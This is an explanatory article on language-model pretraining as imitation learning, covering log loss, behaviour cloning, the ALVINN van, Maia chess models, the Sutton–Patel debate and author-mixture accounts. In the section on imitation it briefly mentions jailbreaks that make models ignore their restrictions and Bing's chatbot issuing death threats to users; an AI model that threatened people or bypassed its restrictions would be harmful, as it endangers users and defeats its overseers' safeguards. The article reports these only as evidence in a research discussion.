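# Language model pretraining as imitation learning, and what the model is trained to match

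## Next-token prediction and behaviour cloning

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Developers make such a model mainly by pretraining, in which they collect a very large body of text, the corpus, and adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour) so that it gives more probability to the token that actually follows at each point. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because every passage already contains its own continuation.

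Imitation learning means learning to act from a record of what someone else did, and pretraining exactly fits its simplest form, behaviour cloning. In behaviour cloning, the learner copies a demonstrator, such as a driver. But a pretraining corpus contains the work of millions of authors who often disagree with one another, along with a growing amount of text from earlier language models, so it is not obvious whom or what a pretrained model imitates. The answer affects whether a model can outdo the people whose writing it learned from, how its mistakes develop over a long text, and which traits an AI assistant carries over from the corpus.

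### From corpus to assistant

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole course of training for six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which few developers do. Four of the models were trained on the same corpus of 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens at this stage. A second stage, mid-training, used the same next-token objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents at work.

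The last stage was post-training, which turns a base model, one that has only been pretrained, into an assistant. The team first used reinforcement learning. They let the largest model act in settings such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, had a verifier score the outcomes, and strengthened the behaviour that succeeded. In a final round, they returned to imitation and trained the model on selected demonstrations.

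Pretraining uses much more data than the later stages of training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, a smaller open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in mid-training and 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training, or about one unique post-training token for every 300 before it.

A language model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. To generate text, separate software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. At temperature $T$, the software raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, temperature 1 leaves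 them unchanged, while temperature 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that only plain sampling at temperature 1 produces text that follows the model's own distribution exactly. Claims about what pretraining leads a model to match are therefore claims about temperature 1, and most people who use an assistant see something a little different.

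### A van that learned to steer

In imitation learning, the learner gets recorded demonstrations but no reward signal to score its performance. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, the usual motive is that people can often show a behaviour, such as grasping an object, far more easily than they can write down a reward that would produce it. The learner must find a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Behaviour cloning treats this as an ordinary prediction problem, in which the learner predicts the demonstrator's next action from the current state.

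The classic case is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a converted Chevrolet van. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how the network learned while a person drove. Its input was the current camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and its target was the person's current steering direction. It had no map, lane rules or measure of good driving. The network had five hidden units and 30 output units, each output unit representing one steering direction. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, it could steer the van along the same road, and along stretches it had not been trained on, at up to the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

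A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of steering back after drifting off. But the network would sooner or later drift when it drove by itself. Pomerleau therefore used software to make 14 copies of each camera image, seven shifted to the left and seven to the right by different amounts, and used geometry to calculate how the driver's steering would have to change for each one.

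The demonstrator is whatever produced the recorded actions. Machine-learning papers usually call it an "expert", but Foster and colleagues stress that their expert is an arbitrary policy and need not be a good one. It need not be human either. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes the original 1988 system, in which the network learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each with a steering curve that the software had calculated. Learning from a human driver was still only planned.

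The early network also had trouble at forks. It could output two widely different directions at once, one for each branch, and the steering then often swung back and forth between them. Forks are rare on most roads, but the equivalent is common in text, where a sentence can nearly always continue in several reasonable ways.

### Text as a sequence of actions

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, explain how the driving example applies to writing. They start from the Markov decision process, the general framework for step-by-step decisions. It consists of states, actions and a rule for how one state leads to the next, each of which has a counterpart in text.

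| Imitation learning | Road-following network | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Current camera image | The text so far |
| Action | Steering direction | The next token |
| Transition | The van moves and the view changes | The token joins the end of the text |
| Trajectory | One recorded drive | One document |
| Horizon | Number of steering decisions in the drive | Number of tokens in the document |
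| Policy | The network | The model |
| Demonstrator | The driver | Whatever produced the corpus |

In the sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees", the state after three words is the string "Water boils at", and the recorded action is "100". The transition appends this action to the string, so the new state is "Water boils at 100", and the next recorded action is "degrees". A policy gives the probability of each possible next token for every possible string, so a language model is a policy.

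In two respects text is a tidier world than the road. The transition holds no surprises, whereas a van may skid. And the state contains every earlier action, because the text so far is the complete list of tokens already written. A single camera image tells the network nothing about where the van was ten seconds ago. (The text so far does leave out whatever the author knew and did not write down.)

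### What a minimal loss requires

Write $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the tokens of a document, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $t$ after everything before it. The log loss at that position is minus the logarithm of this probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a token to which the model gave probability one half costs 1 bit, a near-certain token costs almost nothing, and a token that the model had all but ruled out costs a great deal. The loss of a whole document $x$ adds up the losses of its tokens:

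$$\ell_\theta(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average of $\ell_\theta$ over all documents in the corpus. If we treat $x_{<t}$ as the state and $x_t$ as the action, this is the behaviour cloning objective with log loss.

The log loss summed over a document's tokens equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole document. This is because the chain rule of probability makes the probability of a document the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a document probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The losses are 1.00, 2.32 and 0.15 bits, which add up to 3.47. The whole document has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, and minus the logarithm of 0.09 is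 also 3.47 bits. Minimising the log loss therefore means choosing the parameters that make the whole corpus as probable as possible. Rohatgi and colleagues describe next-token prediction with the log loss as maximum likelihood estimation over complete sequences.

"Document" is a slight simplification here. As Aboulalaâ explains, developers join the texts into one long stream and cut it into blocks of fixed length, so a long article spans several blocks and short ones share a block.

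What would a perfect score look like? Let $P$ be the corpus distribution, meaning the probabilities with which texts occur in the idealised source from which the corpus comes, and let $q$ be the model's distribution. For any text $x$ that the source can produce,

$$-\log q(x) = -\log P(x) + \log\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

Averaging both sides over texts from the source gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[-\log q(x)\big]}_{\text{expected log loss}} = \underbrace{H(P)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{D(P\,\|\,q)}_{\text{divergence}}$$

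The entropy $H(P)$ is the loss that remains even when a predictor has $P$ exactly right. It depends only on $P$, so no change to the model can lower it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D(P\,\|\,q)$ is the extra loss from predicting with $q$ instead of $P$. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a textbook, explains it as the average number of extra bits needed to encode texts from $P$ with a code designed for $q$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $P$. The expected log loss is therefore lowest only when $q$ is the corpus distribution $P$.

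A small case makes this concrete. Suppose that after some context the corpus continues with token a 60% of the time, b 30% and c 10%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities pays

0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.30 bits

on average, which is the entropy. A more confident model that gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 pays

0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 4.32 + 0.1 × 4.32 ≈ 1.82 bits.

The difference of 0.52 bits is the divergence. Both models rank a first, so both would score 60% if judged only on how often their top choice was right. In the simplest version of behaviour cloning, which Foster and colleagues describe for a demonstrator that always takes the same action in the same state, the learner minimises the number of mismatches. That number is the same for both models, but the log loss is clearly lower for the one with less confident predictions. A model that gave c zero probability would have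 an infinite average loss, because c does sometimes come next.

The log loss therefore trains a model to reproduce the frequencies of continuations, not to pick the best one. If a is the correct answer to a question, and b and c are popular mistakes that together make up 40% of the continuations in the data, the ideal model still writes a mistake 40% of the time. Aboulalaâ likewise argues that a high probability means a continuation is typical, and that nothing in the objective refers to whether it is true.

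Developers can measure only the sum of the decomposition's two terms, however, because the entropy of real text is unknown. A model's loss gives an upper bound on that entropy. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used this bound to study the language itself. They trace the method to a game in which the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of an English text, and they note that language models are trained to do essentially the same thing. They ran four models on web text and found that the loss kept falling as the models received more preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. The loss per character was higher for poems than for web pages or Wikipedia. On long contexts, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. This is weak evidence that their loss was close to the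 true entropy, and so that they nearly matched $P$, because models with similar designs and similar data could also share the same shortfall.

### Where the translation strains

The mathematics requires a demonstrator's policy, and we can always define one for a corpus as the frequencies of the continuations that follow each context. But no one ever followed this policy. The 60–30–10 split in the example above might come from one undecided writer, or from three groups of writers, each certain of a different continuation.

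Software also writes some of the text that models are trained on. About 10 trillion tokens of the text in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, although *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the aim of pretraining as a model that can "output human-like text". The developers of *K2-Horizon* chose the proportions of the mix by predicting which blend would give the best benchmark scores, so the frequencies in the corpus partly reflect what they wanted their model to be good at. Such a corpus does not fit Aboulalaâ's definition of the target as the distribution of passages drawn at random from all the text produced in a language.

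For most models, outsiders cannot check any of this. They usually know precisely how a model was trained to imitate text, but only roughly what text it was trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compared the public documentation of 41 language model releases. Of these, 37 met its standard for stating the training objective, and 37 met it for the size of the corpus. Only three met it for the mix of subject areas, and two for the mix of languages.

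Pretraining also has no task. The driver of the van was trying to stay on the road, so the network can be judged on how well it does that. The people who wrote the corpus were trying to inform, sell, amuse, complain, pass an exam or get a program to run. The lack of a task does less harm to the mathematics than one might expect, because an imitation learner never sees a reward anyway. Rohatgi and colleagues discuss a result for text and similar settings, where the state records all past actions. Across all ways of scoring finished documents between 0 and 1, the largest possible shortfall in the model's average score relative to the demonstrator's equals the total variation distance between their two distributions (the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one set of documents). A model that matched the corpus distribution would therefore do as well as its source on every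 task. The missing task matters more when the match is imperfect. A steering error of one degree on a wide, straight road is harmless because the van can still stay on the road. The log loss counts every departure from the corpus in bits, and without a goal there is no way to tell which departures are harmless.

A third strain comes from the difference between training and use. During training, every context the model receives is text it did not write, and the correct next token is on record. During use, the model's own output becomes part of its context, so an early mistake can lead to others, as when Pomerleau's van drifted off the centre line. Separate theorems address the conditions under which small errors grow. Pomerleau's remedy has no direct equivalent for text. He could use geometry to calculate the right steering for a view the driver had never seen, but no formula gives the way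 an author would have continued a paragraph that a model has spoiled. Some imitation learning methods ask the demonstrator what to do in such cases, but the people who wrote a corpus are not available to ask.

### Three readings of the target

Calling the corpus distribution the target leaves open what its probabilities describe in the world. Researchers and users give three broad answers.

- On the first reading the target is a human author, and the model approximates a person who has the text so far in view and carries on writing.
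- On the second it is a population of authors, and the model approximates a mixture, in which chance first picks an author and that author then writes.
- On the third it is the whole generative process, which takes in the authors and also the events they report, the editing, the machines and the selection that decided which texts reached the corpus.

Under all three readings, the same ideal model minimises the expected loss. That model matches the probabilities, whatever they describe, so measuring the loss cannot support one reading over another. If every model were perfect and every prompt ordinary, the choice of reading would not matter.

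Neither condition holds. Aboulalaâ notes that in general no setting of a model's parameters reproduces the target exactly, which statisticians call misspecification. Training then moves the model toward the nearest distribution it can represent, with distance weighted by how often each context occurs in the source, so rare contexts have little influence and contexts that never occur have none.

*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) shows that models with the same loss can behave very differently on prompts unlike their training data. The researchers trained a small model on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the model prompts that already broke the order rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether its completions still evened out the counts. They did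 in 43.7% of cases, although nothing in the loss favoured this. Two more models were trained with an extra term that pushed one towards such completions and the other away from them. All three models reached the same minimal loss on test strings, but their behaviour on the rule-breaking prompts differed widely. The researchers also proved that when prompts are very rare, rather than impossible, under the training distribution, a second model can be arbitrarily close to the first in divergence and still lack its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

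A model's inductive bias determines its behaviour in such places. This bias is the tendency of its architecture and training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others, and the three readings are different guesses about where it leads. For example, a laboratory notebook unlike any in the corpus might break off just before a measured value. Someone who thinks of the model as a human author will expect it to give the number a physicist would guess. On the population reading, the number should depend on what kind of person the notebook seems to belong to, so a careless style should lead to a careless figure. If the model has learned something about the process that produced the text, its number should lean towards what the instrument would have shown.

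## The view that the model copies a human author

Apart from synthetic text, almost every document in a corpus has a human author, whose subject, purpose, vocabulary and opinions mostly stay the same throughout. The case for viewing pretraining as the imitation of a human author rests on this consistency. An opinion on the first page makes the same opinion more likely on the last, so a model that infers who is writing will predict the rest of the document better than one that treats each sentence as having no particular author.

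The essay *LLMs roleplay characters* gives the example of an unfinished product review. The writer says that her skin used to feel tight and flaky and that she has used a new moisturizer for six weeks, but the text stops just before she reports how her skin feels now. The essay argues that completing the review requires a model of its author, who is probably a woman with dry skin who reads skincare forums and spends too much on make-up. The review states little of this, but all of it helps predict the next words.

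The log loss makes the argument exact. Suppose a context leaves no doubt that author $a$ is writing, and let $\pi_a(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ be the probability that $a$ would write token $x_t$ next. Every document in the source that begins with this context then comes from $a$, so

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \pi_a(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

When the context identifies the author, $P$ is that person's policy, and the ideal model matches it. How useful this view is depends on how often the context identifies the author and how much authors differ. The best measurements come from chess.

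### Models of a single player

Online chess sites record tens of thousands of decisions by the same person, which hardly any body of writing does. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) used such records from Lichess, a free chess site, to build models of individual players.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program with the network design of AlphaZero. AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, but Maia's developers trained it on human games. Maia also chooses moves without searching ahead, as *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out. It is therefore an example of behaviour cloning of a population. Maia has nine versions, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900, and the best of them matched the human's move a little over 52% of the time.

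McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained the 1900 version further on one person's games (fine-tuning). They tested it on games by the same person that they had left out of training, ignoring each side's first five moves, which players often repeat from habit. The table gives the share of moves on which each model's top choice matched the player's move.

| Games the player had on record | Maia version nearest the player's rating | Model fine-tuned on the player |
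|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

A difference of five percentage points is enough to tell players apart. The researchers took one player's moves from 100 games, ran the models of 400 players on them, and named the player whose model predicted the most moves. They named the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. Nobody had trained the models for this task, and the researchers had expected individuals to differ too little for personal models to beat the general ones by much.

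The copying extended to mistakes. When the researchers used only blunders, meaning moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10%, identification improved slightly, from 98.3% to 98.9%.

The same person may play differently in the same position on another day, so a match rate of 58% does not mean that the model misjudged the player on the other 42% of moves. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* criticises move matching for ignoring this variability. Log loss is the fairer measure. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report it as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. The personal models had a perplexity of 1.95 and Maia 2.15, or roughly 0.96 and 1.10 bits per move.

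Here the model does copy a person, because the researchers sorted the games by player before training and gave each player a separate set of parameters. Pretraining instead uses one set of parameters for all authors, and the model can infer who is writing only from the context.

The personal models also depend heavily on other people's games. With 1,000 games, fine-tuning made Maia worse, and starting from random parameters instead of Maia's hurt performance considerably. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) presents a successor, Maia4All, that needs far fewer games from each individual because it relies even more on other players' games. Its developers first train it on a set of prototype players with about 2,500 games each. A second network then matches a new player to similar prototypes. As few as 20 games are enough for the final adjustment, but only because the model has already learned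 how players vary.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, accepts that language models copy people and considers this a weakness. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn from records of a situation and what a person did in it. He argued that they can therefore predict what a person would say but not what will happen. The people they mimic have a model of the world, but in his view language models do not gain one by mimicking them.

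Sutton's main argument is that language models lack ground truth, by which he means something independent against which to check a belief. A learner that predicts what will happen can check its prediction against what does happen, and a learner that pursues a reward can judge its action by the reward it receives. A language model in use gets no such feedback on whether its output was the right thing to say, and Sutton holds that without a goal there is no right thing to say. He adds that the result of pretraining can't be called prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an initial belief about some truth and the set-up contains no truth for it to be about.

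Patel objected that next-token prediction is a prediction followed by a correction. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, so it is an action rather than the world's response to one. Patel is right about training, when the next token is already in the text and is therefore an observation, while Sutton is right about use, when the model produces the token itself.

Sutton also denied that a language model predicts how the other person in a conversation will respond. This is harder to defend, because a corpus contains interviews, plays and forum threads, and a model trained on them has to predict the answers as well as the questions. Patel pointed out that one can ask a model what a user might say next. Sutton replied that the model would not be surprised if the user said something else, since nothing in it would change as a result. This objection is about the lack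 of learning after training, but a model can make a prediction without learning from the outcome.

Sutton put more weight on this complaint in 2026, when he appeared on Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* with Javed, a former student with whom he had founded the company Oak Lab. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) had argued that methods which improve with more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He now called language models both a positive and a negative example of this, because they turn enormous amounts of computation into ability but depend on a finite internet in a much larger world. He also said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but that in practice people who are fond of prior knowledge tend to neglect learning. He said that a language model's knowledge stays correct because people correct it during post-training and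 then freeze it.

### Whether imitation is a form of reinforcement learning

Patel developed his side in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he describes imitation learning as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Each episode lasts one token, and the reward increases with how well the model predicted the next token.

This holds mathematically if the "action" is the model's whole list of probabilities and the reward is minus the log loss, but not if the action is a single guess that earns a point for a match. With the 60–30–10 split from the earlier example, always guessing the most common token earns 0.6 points on average, while guessing in proportion to the corpus earns 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. That reward, unlike the log loss, would therefore push the model to write the most common token every time. Even with the log-loss reward, the model's prediction has no consequences,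 and the reward measures agreement with what somebody wrote.

Patel grants that this is not ground truth, but he argues that it is more useful to ask whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later, and he thinks it obviously does. Developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they could not have done so starting from a random network. A learner rewarded only for a correct proof must first produce one by chance. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with admittedly invented figures: a random network might solve a hard proof problem with probability $10^{-50}$, and the same network after pretraining with probability one in a thousand. The pretrained network should produce some successes to reinforce within a few thousand attempts, while the random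 network would practically never produce any.

Patel also cites two programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo started with human games and became superhuman, and AlphaZero started with none and became stronger still. He takes this to show that human data need not hold a system back. AlphaZero also shows that Go doesn't require human data, but Go is a poor guide to language here. Random play in Go still produces a winner, so a program has a reward to learn from at the start, whereas random text would almost never earn a reward for proving a theorem.

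Patel's reply answers Sutton's argument about prior knowledge. A prior does need a truth to be about, but a proof checker or a set of software tests can supply that truth after pretraining, and the successes of reinforcement learning on pretrained models are good evidence that the prior was useful. The reply does not challenge Sutton's account of pretraining itself. Patel also says that the prior may be "just a model of humans", and regards the choice between that name and "world model" as a matter of wording. But the distinction matters for what a model is trained to match, because a model of what people say and a model of what happens will give different answers wherever most people are wrong.

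Sutton's objection to frozen models also still holds, and Byrnes has made it more precise. In the discussion below *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines a man, Joe, spending a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes says language models are good at imitating Joe before and after that month, but they do not learn to imitate how he changed in between, at least not well enough to work out a subject absent from their data. Developers might still build a system that keeps learning, but Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that this learning would come from the code that gathers new data and updates the parameters, not from imitation.

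A commenter objected that this describes a bad imitation of humans, not a limit on imitation itself, since a perfect copy of Joe would learn as Joe does. The objection is fair in principle, but most documents show their author at one stage of knowledge, and the corpus contains few records of anyone moving from one stage to the next.

### Imitation without a wish to imitate

People also copy one another, but Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that they do it by an entirely different mechanism from language models. A person's brain predicts sights and sounds when watching someone else, but it has to send commands to muscles when acting. No simple rule converts those predictions into commands, so a person has to want to imitate and then work out how. People are also selective about whom they imitate, and may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, or be put off it because someone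 they despise does.

Pretraining has no such gap. A language model can learn by supervised prediction of its own actions because it reads and writes the same tokens. When it observes that the next letter in some context is "a", the adjustment that improves its prediction also makes it output "a" in that context. Byrnes calls this a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour. Sutton made much the same observation on the Sequoia podcast. A pupil who hears that the capital of France is Paris still has to work out which mouth movements produce the word, because nobody can supply those as examples. Sutton concludes from this that no animal learns by supervised prediction of its own actions.

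On this view, a model can behave like a person without any motive to do so. It may reply politely only because people usually write politely in that position, not because it plans to please or deceive anyone. Byrnes attributes nearly all the skilled behaviour of mid-2025 language models to such copying, though he expects the share to fall if reinforcement learning grows.

He writes that human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride", because they underlie the behaviour that the model copies. On his account, the model has no desire to imitate, but imitation may have given it something that works the way the author's desires do.

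*Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disagrees with that last step, arguing that predicting a person does not normally turn the predictor into that person and that the human-like output is a mask over something quite unlike a human. Here too, only unusual prompts can help decide between these views, and Byrnes concedes that models do not always respond to them as a person would. He mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and the death threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users. Such cases are evidence against a faithful copy of a person, but they do not show that there is a single alien character underneath, because a patchy copy would also fail in odd places.

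### What the reading predicts

If a pretrained model copies human authors, it should have their habits, including bad ones. The chess models strongly support this, since the blunders of the players they copied were as recognisable as the rest of those players' moves. The model's ability should also be close to that of the author it is copying. It should continue a student's essay as the student would, misconceptions included, even if it could continue a professor's lecture correctly. Whether a model can exceed its author's ability is a separate question.

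There is less to copy when the demonstrators are very good. McIlroy-Young and colleagues made preliminary attempts to model grandmasters and did not get the same gains. They suspect that an ordinary chess engine, built to find good moves, already predicts the strongest players well because those players so often choose nearly the best move. Similarly, in text, one can predict a careful accountant's answer to a long multiplication by doing the calculation, without knowing who the accountant is.

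This reading also implies that each document has a single point of view, but a forum thread has many authors. A model that kept the first poster's opinions throughout would predict the replies badly, because replies often disagree. A defender could apply the reading to passages instead of documents, so that the model copies whoever is writing now and switches when a new username appears. This answers most of the objection, but the model also has to predict when the next person will post and who it will be, which isn't part of any participant's policy.

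A chess game has the same structure, with two people moving in turn. The single-player models don't have the problem because they predict only one side's moves.

Quotations raise a different difficulty. When a reporter quotes a minister, the reporter decides where the quotation begins and ends, but the minister chose the words. We can still treat the reporter as the only demonstrator, as we would a novelist who writes every character's lines. But an author's policy then includes speaking as other people, so text by a single author may contain more than one point of view.

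On a co-written encyclopedia page, even a passage has no single author. One editor writes a sentence, another tones it down, and a third later deletes the example after it. The person who wrote a given word may never have seen the final version of the text before it. The corpus still gives probabilities for that word given the preceding text, but those probabilities are not any person's policy for choosing it.

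Even when a document has just one author, the best prediction from a short context may not match how any author would continue. Suppose that half the reviews opening with "This moisturizer is" come from satisfied customers, who continue with "great" 90% of the time and "useless" 10%, and half come from dissatisfied customers, who do the reverse. Each word then follows half the time in the corpus. The best prediction is therefore 50–50, which has an average loss of 1 bit, while copying either kind of customer gives an average loss of 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 3.32 ≈ 1.74 bits. The reviewer knew from her first word whether she liked the product, but the model can only infer this from the text. If the next word is "great", the odds that she is satisfied rise to nine to one, and the best prediction for the rest of the review moves most of the way to how a satisfied customer would continue.

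The chess results give some idea of how much evidence it takes. With all the moves from 10 games, McIlroy-Young and colleagues still identified 86% of players. Without the first 15 moves by each side, the figure for 10 games fell to 11%, because by then the familiar openings were over and nearly every position was new. The researchers also calculated a number of moves $m$ that is sure to be enough. If there are $n$ candidates, and each model's match rate is higher by a fraction $\varepsilon$ on its own player than on others, identification succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

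$$m > \frac{24}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]$$

For 400 players, match rates of 55% and 50% (so $\varepsilon = 0.1$) and a 90% chance of success, the bound is about 19,900 moves. This is cautious, since 100 games, or roughly 4,000 moves, were enough in practice. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. For 4 million players it is about 42,000 moves, little more than twice as many, so having many candidates is less of an obstacle than it seems. But the bound assumes a well-trained model of every candidate, and a language model has almost no data from which to build one for a person who left only one short review in the corpus.

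## The view that the model copies a population of authors

When the start of a document does not reveal who wrote it, the ideal model has to allow for several possible authors. The moisturizer example had two kinds of customer, but the same calculation works for any number of authors. On this reading, the target is a mixture of all the authors in the corpus, with more weight on those who wrote more of it. The model approximates an individual only when the context points to one.

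### Inferring the author from the text

Let $w_a$ be author $a$'s share of the corpus, counted in tokens because a block of training text can begin anywhere in a document. Let $\pi_a(x)$ be the probability that author $a$ writes the text $x$. The probability of the text so far is then a weighted sum over authors:

$$P(x_{<t}) = \sum_a w_a\, \pi_a(x_{<t})$$

To get the probability of the next token, we divide the probability of the text with that token by the probability of the text without it:

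$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\sum_a w_a\, \pi_a(x_{<t})\, \pi_a(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_b w_b\, \pi_b(x_{<t})} = \sum_a P(a \mid x_{<t})\, \pi_a(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $P(a \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that $a$ is the author, given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, it equals $w_a\, \pi_a(x_{<t})$ divided by the sum of that product over all authors. Each new token multiplies an author's weight by the probability that this author would have written it, and rescaling makes the weights sum to 1 again. If one author's weight reaches 1, the formula reduces to that author's policy, so imitating a single author is a special case of the mixture.

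Suppose that experts write 30% of the tokens on some medical subject and laypeople write 70%. At a certain point in a passage, an expert would use a particular technical phrase with probability 0.20 and a layperson with probability 0.02. If the phrase appears, the two weights become

expert: 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060

layperson: 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.014

and the expert's share rises from 0.30 to 0.060 / 0.074 ≈ 0.81. Now suppose the passage goes on to answer a factual question, which experts get right with probability 0.9 and laypeople with probability 0.4. Without the phrase, the chance of a correct answer is 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.55. With it, the chance is 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.4 ≈ 0.81. (The two figures of 0.81 agree only by coincidence.)

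The phrase contains no information about the answer, so the whole gain comes from a better guess about who is writing. A second, equally informative phrase would raise the expert's share to 0.98 and the chance of a correct answer to 0.89. More such phrases cannot raise that chance above 0.9, because a weighted average never exceeds the largest value being averaged. This limit applies to answers sampled one at a time, not to a majority vote over many of them.

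A model can produce these numbers without a list of authors. The log loss rewards the right total, however the model computes it.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on a small corpus, an imaginary encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and does not state the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them.

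This encyclopedia is incoherent as a whole, but 31% of the articles that the trained network generated were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the other 36% only with an O-type author. These shares are close to the even split in the data. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. This may be the highest accuracy the text allows. If each token is one statement, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an O-type author will draw the first five statements from a single set one time in 16. In those cases, even an ideal reader would mistake the author for an A or a B, so it would be right about 98% of the time overall.

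For real text, Andreas replaces the three types with a population of people who each have beliefs and desires. A person drawn from this population forms an intention to communicate something and puts it into words. The corpus contains only the words, and he describes a language model as a smoothed version of the resulting distribution. He acknowledges that this theory simplifies why people write, and that some text comes from automated processes with no intention behind them.

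### Picking up a task from a prompt

The mixture could also explain in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ending with "Marie Curie was". The language model GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability, though nobody had trained it to learn from examples.

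Their hidden variable is a "concept" shared by a whole document, and not an author. A Wikipedia biography, for instance, usually moves from name to nationality to occupation. A model trained on such documents has to infer the concept in order to continue them well, and can do the same with a prompt. The formula is the mixture again, with concepts in place of authors:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

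A prompt of this kind is unlike an ordinary document, however, because no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The text inside each example is evidence for the right concept, but the joins between examples can mislead the model. Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still identify the right concept under a certain condition. For each rival concept, they add up the KL divergences between the right concept's predictions and the rival's over the tokens of one example. If the total exceeds a bound on the error that a join can introduce, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. When this holds for every rival, the model's top answer approaches the best possible one. Concepts too similar to meet the condition also make similar predictions, so confusing them does less harm. The proof assumes that the model matches its training distribution exactly, and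 that the documents come from a simple statistical process that moves between hidden states and emits one token at each step.

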